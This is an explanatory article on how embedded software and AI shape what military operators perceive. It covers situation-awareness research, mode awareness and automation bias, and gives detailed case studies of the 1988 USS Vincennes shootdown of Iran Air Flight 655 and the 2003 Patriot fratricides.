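# Embedded AI in Military Information Systems and What Operators Notice of It

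## How software comes between a sensor and the person who relies on it

Embedded AI is a machine-learning component that sits inside a larger system and delivers its output to the user as ordinary system data. Military information systems contain a growing amount of it. One model translates an intercepted phone call before an analyst reads the transcript. Another moves a radio to a clearer frequency. Others merge reports from several sensors into a single symbol on a map, or pick out the computer network alerts that are worth a look. Operators seldom see the raw signal. An operator here is anyone who acts on the resulting display or report, from a radio user to a commander.

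Software between a sensor and an operator can change what the operator perceives without the operator knowing about the change, or even about the software. It can also mislead operators who know about it, because they stop checking its output. The two problems look much alike after an accident but need different remedies. A label or a briefing may help operators who did not know about the software, but it does little for those who knew and had stopped checking. Most of the terms for distinguishing the two problems come from aviation psychology, and many are older than machine learning.

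### Situational awareness and how to measure it

Situational awareness means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley published this three-level model in 1995. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) illustrates it with an air traffic controller, who perceives the identity and position of each aircraft (level 1), works out where each is supposed to go and how the weather affects that (level 2), and projects whether two courses will cross (level 3). People need only the information that their task requires.

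An error at one level carries into the levels above it. If software puts the wrong identity beside a symbol, a controller can reason correctly from it and still reach a wrong projection, without sensing that anything is wrong. Experience protects against this only partly. Experts take in a scene quickly by relying on their expectations, and Green and colleagues note that they can therefore miss a detail that contradicts those expectations, such as an aircraft whose type does not match the controller's slip of flight details.

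Testers can ask people how aware they felt. Such surveys are cheap and interrupt nothing, but people cannot report what they failed to notice. In a popular one, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, people rate their understanding of the situation, the demands on their attention, and how much attention they had available. Critics object that it largely measures workload, and a meta-analysis that Green and colleagues cite suggests that its scores do not predict how well people answer factual questions about the situation.

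In Endsley's own method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), testers ask pilots factual questions directly. A pilot flies a simulated mission, and at a random moment the simulation freezes and the displays go blank. The pilot then answers a random selection of questions about the situation, such as where the other aircraft are or how fast his own is going. The computer has recorded the true state at the freeze, and testers mark each answer right or wrong within a tolerance, perhaps ten miles an hour for groundspeed. Endsley's instructions, in a chapter of Garland and Endsley (1995), *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, prevent pilots from preparing for the test in the obvious ways. No freeze comes in the first three to five minutes, and no two come within a minute of each other. The questions cover the whole task, because people shift their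 attention to whatever they expect a tester to ask about.

To test whether freezing a mission disturbs it, Endsley had six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions against four computer-controlled enemies. In a third of the missions the pilots knew there would be no freeze, in another third they expected one that never came, and in the rest the expected freeze came. Kills were almost identical across the three conditions (p = .861). Pilots lost their own aircraft slightly more often when they expected a freeze that never came, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .223). With only six pilots, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The meta-analyses that Green and colleagues cite are more reassuring. They find that SAGAT is reliable and that its scores predict performance.

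Collier and Follesø, in the same conference volume, adapted the method to nuclear control rooms and sorted the answers more finely, into changes the crew reported, changes it missed, correct reports of no change, and false alarms. This scoring would suit embedded AI well, because a filter that hides too much should lead to misses, and a classifier that reports things that are not there should lead to false alarms.

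SAGAT needs a simulator, or at least a pause, and field trials rarely allow for one. Green and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US defence department, describe the measurement of awareness in operational tests (typically the last trials before a system goes to the forces) as inconsistent and rarely objective. SAGAT also has a gap, because its questions concern the outside world and an operator could answer every one correctly without knowing that a model had produced the answers. Testing whether the operator knows this takes an extra question about which sensor, person or algorithm a piece of information came from.

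### Written rules and learned models

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the term covers too many unlike systems to be of much use in military debates. They settle on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition of AI as an engineered system that produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations for goals people have set, learns from data, and improves its own behaviour.

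Embedded AI differs from older automation in that it learns from examples. In a rule-based system, engineers write the rules, such as one that labels an aircraft unknown if it flies faster than a certain speed and returns no transponder code. To build a learned model, developers instead give a program labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Engineers can read a written rule to work out what it will do with a given input, but testers have to run a learned model to find out. The model may go wrong on material unlike its training examples without any outward sign. Retraining can also change how it treats the same input while the operator's screen looks the same.

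Military decision-support software has existed since the 1970s, at first as elaborate decision trees. Wood and colleagues describe its shift from hand-made rules towards training on data. Current products use both. MetaConstellation, from the American data-analysis company Palantir, draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship transponders and social media posts. Learned models pick out vehicles in images and extract names and places from text. According to Palantir, users can also write their own rules for automatic notifications. For example, an officer might write a rule that sends an alert whenever a vehicle enters a certain area. The officer knows the rule but does not see the workings of the vision model whose detections trigger it.

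Several of the best-documented accidents with military displays involved rule-based software. These accidents are good evidence of how hidden processing affects operators' perception, but not of how often a learned model errs or on which inputs.

### One radar contact, from echo to symbol

Suppose an aircraft is flying 80 kilometres from a warship. Its echo reaches the antenna mixed with receiver noise and reflections from waves and rain. For each small cell of range and bearing, the radar's processor compares the strength of the return with the average of the surrounding cells, and declares a detection if the return exceeds that average by a set margin. Raising the margin reduces false detections but causes the radar to miss more weak targets, such as a small drone flying low over a rough sea. Many radars also discard returns from objects that are neither approaching nor receding, which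 removes most reflections from the sea surface but can also remove an aircraft crossing at right angles to the beam. None of the returns discarded at this stage appear on any screen.

The next job is to match the detection to a track, the system's running record of one detected object, which appears as a symbol with a number, a position and an identity. For every track it already holds, the software predicts where the object should be by now, and it looks for a detection close to that prediction. It then blends the two. In the simplest case, for a single coordinate,

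new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction),

where *K*, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how far the software weights the measurement over the prediction. With a prediction of 80.0 km, a measurement of 79.6 km and *K* at 0.25, the track moves to 79.9 km, a position that no sensor reported. The blending removes jitter, and it also delays the first sign of a sudden turn. Matching can go wrong more seriously than that. When two aircraft cross, each may come away with the other's record. One aircraft may acquire two tracks, or two may share one. If detections stop, the software can carry the symbol forward on prediction alone for a while. Track numbers can change hands too, as one did before the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988. Where several sensors report on the same object, combining their reports into one estimate or one track is sensor fusion, and the opportunities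 for a mismatch multiply.

Classification attaches a type and an identity to the track. The inputs may include speed, altitude, transponder replies, the object's own radar emissions and the fine structure of the echo. A learned classifier typically produces scores, say 0.55 for a fighter, 0.40 for an airliner and 0.05 for anything else. The screen usually has room for one symbol, so the operator sees a fighter but not the 0.40 score for an airliner.

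Filters then remove whole categories, such as slow objects, objects outside a sector, or friendly aircraft above a certain height, to keep the picture readable. Operators set some of these filters themselves, and others are defaults. Filters can also hide classification errors. If the classifier has labelled a hostile drone as a bird and the filter hides birds, the drone doesn't appear on the display, so the operator has no chance to notice the wrong label.

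The software ranks the remaining tracks by some measure of urgency, perhaps the time until each comes closest to the ship. Ranking doesn't hide any tracks outright, but a busy operator works down from the top and may run out of time before reaching the ninth. The last step is drawing the picture. A position that is thirty seconds old can look just like a fresh one, and a solid red symbol makes a doubtful identification look the same as a certain one.

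Each step takes the previous step's output as its input. A later step cannot restore what an earlier one discarded unless someone has kept the raw data and built a way to retrieve it.

### Where automation enters the task

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed describing automation by the part of a task it takes over. They distinguished four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, still counts the scheme among the mature foundations for designing cockpits. The simulation study *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* uses a similar split into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one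 and implementing it.

On the warship, detection, filtering and ranking belong to acquisition because they determine which data reach the operator and in what order. Tracking, fusion and classification belong to analysis because they infer something that no single sensor measured. Machine translation is also analysis, while sorting network alerts belongs to both stages. Embedded AI is used mostly in these first two stages, but a radio that changes its own frequency also chooses and acts, and some decision-support systems also rank courses of action. Even so, according to Wood and colleagues, decision-support software contributes mainly by parsing raw intelligence and assembling it into a coherent picture, before any decision is made.

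Arguments over human control of weapons tend to focus on the later stages, where someone chooses and someone fires, and to leave out the earlier stage in which software selects what those people see. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces, with considerable criticism, a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and William Verplank produced in 1978. At level 5 the computer acts only if a human approves. At level 9 it "does the whole job and decides what the human should be told". The scale places these levels on a single line, but a system can be at both at once if each stage is rated separately. An officer may approve every strike, which is level 5 for the decision, while relying on a picture whose contents software selected at close to level 9.

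### Four ways AI can go unnoticed

In the simplest case, the operator does not know that the AI is there. Training may not have covered it, or an update may have added it, and the interface does not show it. In a study of healthcare AI, *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) uses the term "invisible automation" for weak or missing arrangements for keeping people aware of what an automated system is doing. The idea came from his analysis of a fatal 2018 collision involving an Uber self-driving car, and it covers more than not knowing that the system exists. Evidence that operators do not know about an AI is hard to collect, because asking them about it reveals that it exists. A careful study would have to begin with an open question about where the information came from.

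Other operators know that the system contains AI but cannot tell which items the AI produced. A map may use the same symbol for a vehicle that a soldier reported by radio and one that a vision model found in a satellite image. The operator then cannot single out the model's detections for extra caution, and under time pressure will usually trust everything on the map.

Labelling the items on a display does not help an operator see what the AI left out. In his opening commentary to the volume edited by Garland and Endsley, Charles Billings distinguishes the awareness people actually have from the best that anyone could attain with the information available to them. Better training or a clearer presentation can help operators who fall short of what is attainable, but no amount of attention will recover information that never reached them in a usable form. Billings says this usually happens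 because designers did not think the user would need the information, or because they deliberately withheld it to stop the user interfering. He calls this an important cause of "automation opacity". Macrae uses a related term, "hazard masking", for technical features that inadvertently hide or disguise a danger. Both terms apply to an aggressive alert filter.

An operator can know about the AI in general and still forget it in the moment. In a classroom, she would correctly explain that the system uses machine translation or that the identities on the screen are estimates. But at three in the morning, with a decision due, she reads the screen as fact. She will appear informed in training records and surveys. Only a test during the task, or close to it, can distinguish her from an operator who keeps the knowledge in mind.

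### Mode awareness

Research on airline cockpits has come closest to identifying that kind of lapse. A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does with a given input, and mode awareness is knowing which mode the automation is in, what it is doing as a result and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?* (1995), attribute the difficulty to the automation's flexibility, because each additional mode gives the crew another option but also another thing to know about and track.

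*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) shows how an aircraft can change mode without anyone intending it. In one crash it discusses, the airliner had come within 200 feet of its target altitude, which put the automation into a mode for levelling off. The pilot then selected a lower altitude, which in that mode triggered an "open descent" with the engines at idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

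Sarter and Woods also tested twenty airline pilots in a simulated flight designed to expose such gaps. During an aborted takeoff, 65% of the pilots did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was controlling thrust. All of them must have known that airliners have autothrottles. Yet of the pilots who missed it, only 15% could describe the active settings correctly in the debriefing. Sarter and Woods call this minority's knowledge "inert" because the pilots had it but did not apply it. The rest seem to have misunderstood the system, so fewer than 65% of the pilots simply forgot to apply what they knew. Only four of the twenty handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he had followed standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

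*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper that lists military control systems among those with mode-related accidents, attributes the problem to misidentifying the current mode, misunderstanding how it behaves, and failing to predict what it will do. These failures correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, applied to the automation instead of the outside world. A military display has modes in this sense even if no manual uses the word. For example, a filter can be on or off, and a track can follow live detections or run on prediction.

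Explaining automation to people improves their understanding of it more reliably than their performance with it. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) divide mode awareness into general knowledge of how the automation works and awareness of its current state. Over three weeks, 40 drivers used a simulated car that steered and kept its distance by itself until it met a sharp bend, fog or worn road markings. One group had a display showing how close the automation was to its limits, along with sounds and signals through the steering wheel. That group came to understand the automation better, but this did not necessarily make them better at taking over when it cut out.

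### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who supervise an automated process tend to be slower to notice that it has failed, and worse at taking over, than people who were doing the work themselves. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it by giving a navigation task to an expert system (a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning) and then having the system fail. Low situational awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. They concluded that operators most likely lost awareness because they went from actively working something out to passively receiving it. How much control operators kept made a large difference to the loss. Green and colleagues report a similar experiment in which people under full automation understood less of what the situation meant (level 2 awareness) than people under partial automation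 or none.

Tsamados and colleagues describe how the problem can reinforce itself. Operators lose skills and become less sensitive to important signals, and when they then intervene badly, their organisation concludes that it needs more automation. Tsamados and colleagues connect the problem with severe accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of the Air France flight from Rio to Paris.

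In those accidents and in the navigation experiment, people had a failure to respond to. A translation model that turns a joke into a threat raises no alarm, so the analyst who reads its output has no cue to take over. Analysts may not feel out of the loop, because they are still busy making decisions, but they no longer interpret the raw material themselves.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

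Monsaingeon and colleagues define trust as an attitude that people hold towards an agent that helps them reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Trust and reliance often occur together, but either can occur without the other. An officer may distrust a target list and act on it anyway because there is no time to make another, or think highly of a tool and never open it. Someone who acts on a model's output in the belief that it is a plain radar reading relies on the model without knowing that AI is involved, and so has no attitude towards it.

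The literature does not always distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. Midwood defines calibrated trust as reliance that matches a system's capability, uncertainty and context. This is a sensible aim for designers, since too little reliance wastes a good tool and too much leaves nobody monitoring it. But the definition can cause confusion about measurement, because questionnaires record only the attitude, and measuring reliance requires a log of what people did.

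Automation bias means following an automated output that is wrong, or missing something because the automation did not flag it. Tsamados and colleagues connect it with over-trust, which grows the longer a system performs well, until people set aside their own experienced judgement when it conflicts with the system's output. One wrong decision does not establish automation bias. If a classifier is right 95 times in 100 and an unaided operator 80 times, following the classifier is good policy, even though it will produce five errors in every hundred decisions. To show bias, an investigator needs evidence that the operator did not use contrary information that was available, or would have done better without the aid.

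The usual countermeasures, such as training people to question automated advice or requiring a second source, assume that the operator recognises the advice as automated. An analyst who has had this training may still not apply it to a machine-translated intercept if they believe a colleague translated it.

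## Two air-defence shootdowns: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

The Aegis combat system on the cruiser USS *Vincennes* and the US Army's Patriot missile batteries ran on rules that engineers had written by hand, without machine learning. The two accidents are still relevant to embedded AI because investigators documented what the software did and what the crews saw.

*Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The *Vincennes* shootdown is much better documented. Tapes recorded the ship's radar data and many of the buttons its operators pressed, so a reader can compare what a console displayed with what a sailor said aloud seconds later. The main Patriot inquiry published only a summary,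 and much of the rest of the public account comes from an army psychologist who had warned about the system since 1992.

### How Flight 655 came to have two numbers

Aegis combines a long-range radar with computers that track many aircraft at once and share the tracks with other ships. It does not identify aircraft types, so the operators had to, and they could not tell from the radar whether a contact was large or small.

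The ships in the Gulf shared tracks over a data link called Link 11, which let each crew see aircraft that only another ship had detected. Each track had a number so that crews on different ships could be sure they were discussing the same aircraft. When two ships detected the same aircraft independently, it started with two numbers, one from each ship. The software then compared the reports, matched them to a single aircraft, kept one number, and freed the other for use on a different track.

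Flight 655's track number changed in this way within about a minute of the aircraft's first detection. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, reconstructed the sequence from the tapes. Fogarty was a rear admiral on the staff of US Central Command, which ran operations in the region. The computer on *Vincennes* first reported the airliner over the link as 4474. The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 nautical miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131. The *Vincennes* computer correctly matched the two reports, adopted 4131 and sent an instruction over the link to drop 4474. Three minutes later the British warship HMS *Manchester* joined the link and transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the south-east. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a short history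 by the director of the US Navy's history office, describes this second aircraft as a navy jet descending towards its carrier.

No operator on *Vincennes* had to approve the change, but at least one noticed it. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped maintain the air picture, remembered the new number appearing while the airliner was still more than 30 miles away.

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The ship was fighting Iranian small boats throughout. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment around the combat information centre, the darkened room from which the crew directed the fighting. Captain William Rogers learned of the aircraft only about four minutes before he fired. The ranges and altitudes below come from the ship's own data.

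| Time (GMT) | Flight 655 | Aboard *Vincennes* and on the link |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, 900 ft | Radar detects the airliner; its first link number is 4474 |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft | The number changes to 4131 |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 ft | The crew broadcasts its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | An operator reports an F-14 fighter, and another tags the track "F-14" |
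| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | HMS *Manchester* uses 4474 for the navy jet |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 ft | One console calls up 4474 for five seconds; Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | Late in this minute, false reports of a descent reach Rogers |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, above 12,000 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

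According to Cox, Rogers asked for an update on the approaching aircraft during these minutes, using its old number, 4474. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the navy jet, but the airliner was climbing at about 380 knots.

### A transponder signal from the airfield

By then the crew already believed that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14, largely because of one radio reply. Warships interrogate aircraft with a coded signal, and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. Civilian and military aircraft both answer in what the US Navy calls Mode III, while only military aircraft answer in Mode II. Flight 655 answered in Mode III with the code 6760 for the whole flight, and the Aegis computer never attached any other code to its track.

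The ship's identification supervisor also had a separate device that displayed replies from a stretch of range he set, which did not follow a track automatically. Fogarty found that the supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield, and had left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship while the device was still set to the airfield's range. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far, and a Mode II reply with the code 1100 appeared on the device. The ship's intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s, but Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from any of several types of military aircraft on the ground.

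The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuit. The tactical information coordinator interrogated the track again and got only a Mode III reply, but the F-14 report had already spread. A sailor checked the airline timetable and found no matching flight. Cox attributes this to the dark room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the airliner's late departure.

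The device had worked as its designers intended, but it depended on the supervisor remembering a setting while he watched something else. Sarter and Woods found the same problem among airline pilots, who lost track of which mode their automation was in. The identification then lost its provenance, the record of where it came from, when an operator typed "F-14" beside track 4131 on one of the large screens at the front of the room. Anyone who looked up saw an aircraft type next to a computer-generated symbol, with no indication that the type rested on a momentary reply that the main computer had never matched to the track.

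### Explaining a descent that never happened

The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily until the missiles hit it. When an operator selected a track, a small readout on the console listed its number, course, speed, altitude and range, and the altitude for track 4131 kept rising. Yet from about 15 miles out, the tactical information coordinator reported over the captain's circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free, and was shouting towards the end. The officer advising Rogers on air warfare passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

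At Fogarty's request, the navy's medical corps sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They attributed the false reports to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. On this view, the coordinator became certain that the aircraft was an F-14 after the Mode II report, expected it to attack, and perceived an attack. Fogarty also offered a more mundane explanation, that the coordinator may have read out the range, which really was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures himself.

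This account explains why false reports came from people with the correct figures in front of them, and why they began only after the identification as an F-14. But expectation under stress could explain almost any mistaken report, so the account is difficult to test against the tapes. It also doesn't explain where the specific figures came from. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, two of them with a speed of 445 or 450 knots, and the ship's report that afternoon gave 7,800 feet and 445 knots. Fogarty traced one man's 7,800 feet to the falling airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, but he did not trace the speed. The tapes show that the navy jet was flying at 448 knots when one console briefly called up 4474. The match may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if somebody had read out the wrong aircraft's speed.

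Cox's explanation rests on the reassigned track number. If Rogers asked about 4474 and got a correct answer about the navy jet, he could have been told of a false descent without anyone misreading a display. This explanation also has gaps. The question does not appear in Fogarty's minute-by-minute timeline, and technicians could not recover what the captain and his closest advisers did at their consoles, so the tapes can neither confirm nor rule it out. Track 4474 disappeared from the ship's system forty seconds after the console called it up, no later than about 06:53:45. The false reports began on the captain's circuit at roughly that time, and the coordinator kept repeating them after the track had gone. The reassigned number also cannot explain the belief that the aircraft was an F-14, which took hold before HMS *Manchester* joined the link. Finally, the readout for 4474 gave a range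 of 110 miles, which whoever answered the captain must have overlooked.

For 4131, Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover", the fault in which one link number covers two aircraft at the same time. His finding does not address Cox's account, which concerns 4474. That number referred to the airliner at 06:47 and to the jet at 06:51.

The two explanations are compatible. One accurate answer about the wrong aircraft could have suggested a descent, and expectation could have sustained that belief after the track vanished. Two operators remembered the altitude falling as early as 20 to 25 miles out, around the time 4474 was in the system, which fits this sequence. This remains a conjecture because no recording of the question has been found.

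*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, traces both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot accidents to weak contact between developers and operators when contractors were designing the systems years earlier. Military software projects usually fix the requirements first and bring operators in only for testing near the end, when the basic design is too expensive to change. The article argues that this produces awkward interfaces on which critical data are hard to find. That helps explain why the captain of the *Vincennes* had to ask someone for an aircraft's altitude, but not why the person who answered got it wrong.

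The senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that the last of these reports "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the issue. He argued that even an F-14 at 13,000 feet could have attacked, and that the aircraft had come from a partly military airfield, was heading for the ship and had answered no warnings. Rogers testified that the descent was one item among many. If Crowe was right, the aircraft's identification as a possible enemy contributed most to the shootdown. Crist ordered a correction to the standing instructions that had contributed to this identification by telling crews to label every track originating in Iran "unknown, assumed enemy".

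Aboard *Sides*, Commander David Carlson had the same shared track, also labelled F-14, but reached a different conclusion. His crew pointed a missile radar at the aircraft, and it did not react as a fighter probably would have. It was also climbing slowly and emitting no fighter radar signals. Cox says that Carlson judged it to be an airliner, while Fogarty records only that he judged it no threat. Carlson had the advantage of not being in a gun battle. According to Cox, he kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the Aegis radar gave *Vincennes* a better picture than his own. So one captain did defer to Aegis that morning, but he was on another ship and could not see how the *Vincennes* crew was interpreting the data.

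The mistaken picture persisted after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported, when Fogarty's findings came out that August, that Crowe had first told the public the aircraft was diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

### The changes recommended for the displays

Rogers and his advisers worked mainly from four large screens, each 42 inches square. These showed a track's position, course, speed and identity, along with any tag an operator had typed, but they could not show live altitude. An officer had to look down at the small readout on his own console for that. The readout showed one figure at a time, so he had to remember an earlier one to know whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers did not usually consult his readout, preferring to rely on operators who had more training with it.

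Fogarty recommended that the navy consider an option to display altitude on the large screens and look for a way to make the interrogation device follow whichever track its operator had selected. He also asked for an investigation of the overloaded voice circuit and a review of how the navy trained operators to use the device. After seeing a mock-up of the system, Crowe also wanted the screens to show "ascending" or "descending" and to separate vital information from the rest, so that a captain would not have to keep looking from one display to another. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had announced that the navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

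Fogarty's recommendations for Aegis do not mention the reuse of track numbers, which is consistent with his view of the cause. If Cox is right, the recommendations left one of the causes in place, and an altitude display would have helped only if the captain had been looking at the right track.

### How Patriot told a missile from an aircraft

Patriot's software sorts objects largely by how they fly. A ballistic missile follows a steep arc at great speed. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, flies fast and descends towards the radar. The software compares a track's speed, height, rate of descent and direction with a set of limits for each type, and labels the track as the type whose limits it meets. Wide limits allow the software to recognise missiles that the designers never had a chance to measure, but they also cause it to mislabel more aircraft, because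 a jet coming down to land near a battery can look much like a missile aimed at the battery.

On 23 March 2003, a Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile and fired. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) names the two men who died, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, and reports that the inquiry found faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment. The British board of inquiry called the classification criteria generic. They covered anti-radiation missiles used worldwide, but the crews needed criteria based on the missiles Iraq could fire.

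The label also determined what the crew was allowed to do. Defense Science Board (2005), the published summary of an inquiry by a committee that advises the US defence secretary, explains that Patriot's job in this war was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no role against aircraft. The crew could therefore fire on a track labelled as an anti-radiation missile but not on the same track labelled as an aircraft, and they had very little time to decide whether the software was right.

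*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts eleven Patriot engagements in the 2003 war. Two were fratricides, or attacks on their own side, and the other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these nine successful and the ninth probably so, and called the missile defence as a whole a substantial success. It also counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft over the same thirty days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

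With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very accurate classifier produces a worrying share of false targets. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false missiles, alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of the "missiles" on the crews' screens would then be friendly aircraft, even though the software had classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly. An operator who had heard only the 99.99% figure would have little reason to hesitate. The Board similarly noted that, with some 60 batteries watching, there may have been millions of times when one of them observed a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

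### The false track and the F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator intervenes. Commanders left the batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone returned them to ready.

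The second shootdown happened under this arrangement. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a spurious track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the crews to prepare, but the batteries below him were still in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted meeting point, found no ballistic missile there, and locked on to a nearby F/A-18.

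The Defense Science Board describes the F/A-18 as an aircraft that Patriot classified as an attacking ballistic missile. In Hawley's version, the software never classified the F/A-18, because the track it labelled did not correspond to a real object. The right repair depends on which version is correct. Stricter criteria for classifying a track as a missile might have saved the Tornado, but they would be less effective against interference that already looks like a missile's path. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew what they had hit.

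An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and called it hindsight. The director had either never known that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten it under pressure, and Hawley does not claim to know which. The safeguard had also changed the meaning of the familiar order "ready", which amounted to an order to fire when the launchers were on standby and the batteries were in automatic mode.

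### Training crews to trust the software

The Defense Science Board warned that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes, and listed shortfalls instead. The transponder system that should have identified friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not share and match their tracks nearly as well as planners had assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had taught operators to trust the software. That would suit a mass missile attack, in which people would be too slow, but it was a poor match for a war with few missiles and a great many friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support them.

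Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* is more definite than the Board about the Tornado. It concludes that the automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the shootdown, though other systems might have prevented it. The Board's caution seems better founded, since a working transponder check or a better link to other radars could have interrupted the sequence of events before the operators had to judge the label.

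Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything that arrived would be hostile. Patriot's designers adapted Safeguard's logic for lower altitudes, where there were many aircraft and ambiguous tracks. When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That was impractical against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. The army switched to automatic in the 1991 Gulf War and heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, but came home confident. It then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about automated command and control, and after the fratricides one of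 the army's lead investigators told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened.

Operators of older air-defence systems made most engagement decisions themselves, whereas in Patriot's automatic mode they monitor a computer that makes those decisions and have to step in when it goes wrong. Hawley argues that monitoring is a different and harder job, though many people assume it is easier. In his view, the difficulty is that operators are uninvolved until they have seconds to overrule the machine. A general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Patriot made it harder by giving operators few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it. Training consisted largely of rote drills, which taught crews to follow procedures without questioning the software's output. Hawley concludes that an automated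 system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules about human control require.

Hawley wrote this personal account after his own warnings went unheeded, and it gives the army little benefit of the doubt. The Defense Science Board, which had no such history with the system, reached much the same view of the training. Hawley also credits the army with accepting that the system could be wrong, adding oversight before a launch, and teaching trainees how to query a classification. But training was not much longer in 2017 than before the war, and similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

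Training the crew to question the system's labels would not have helped in an earlier Patriot failure, which involved a timing error. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* recounts that the error, which was in the software, made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran without a restart. Engineers knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long.

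### What the two crews knew about their software

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the army's use of Patriot with the navy's use of Aegis. It attributes the differences to doctrine, training and certification, any of which can build automation bias into an organisation, and notes that accidents remain possible even where an organisation has worked to prevent that bias. The Patriot evidence supports this account well, but *Vincennes* does not fit it easily, because much of what went wrong there had little to do with trusting a machine.

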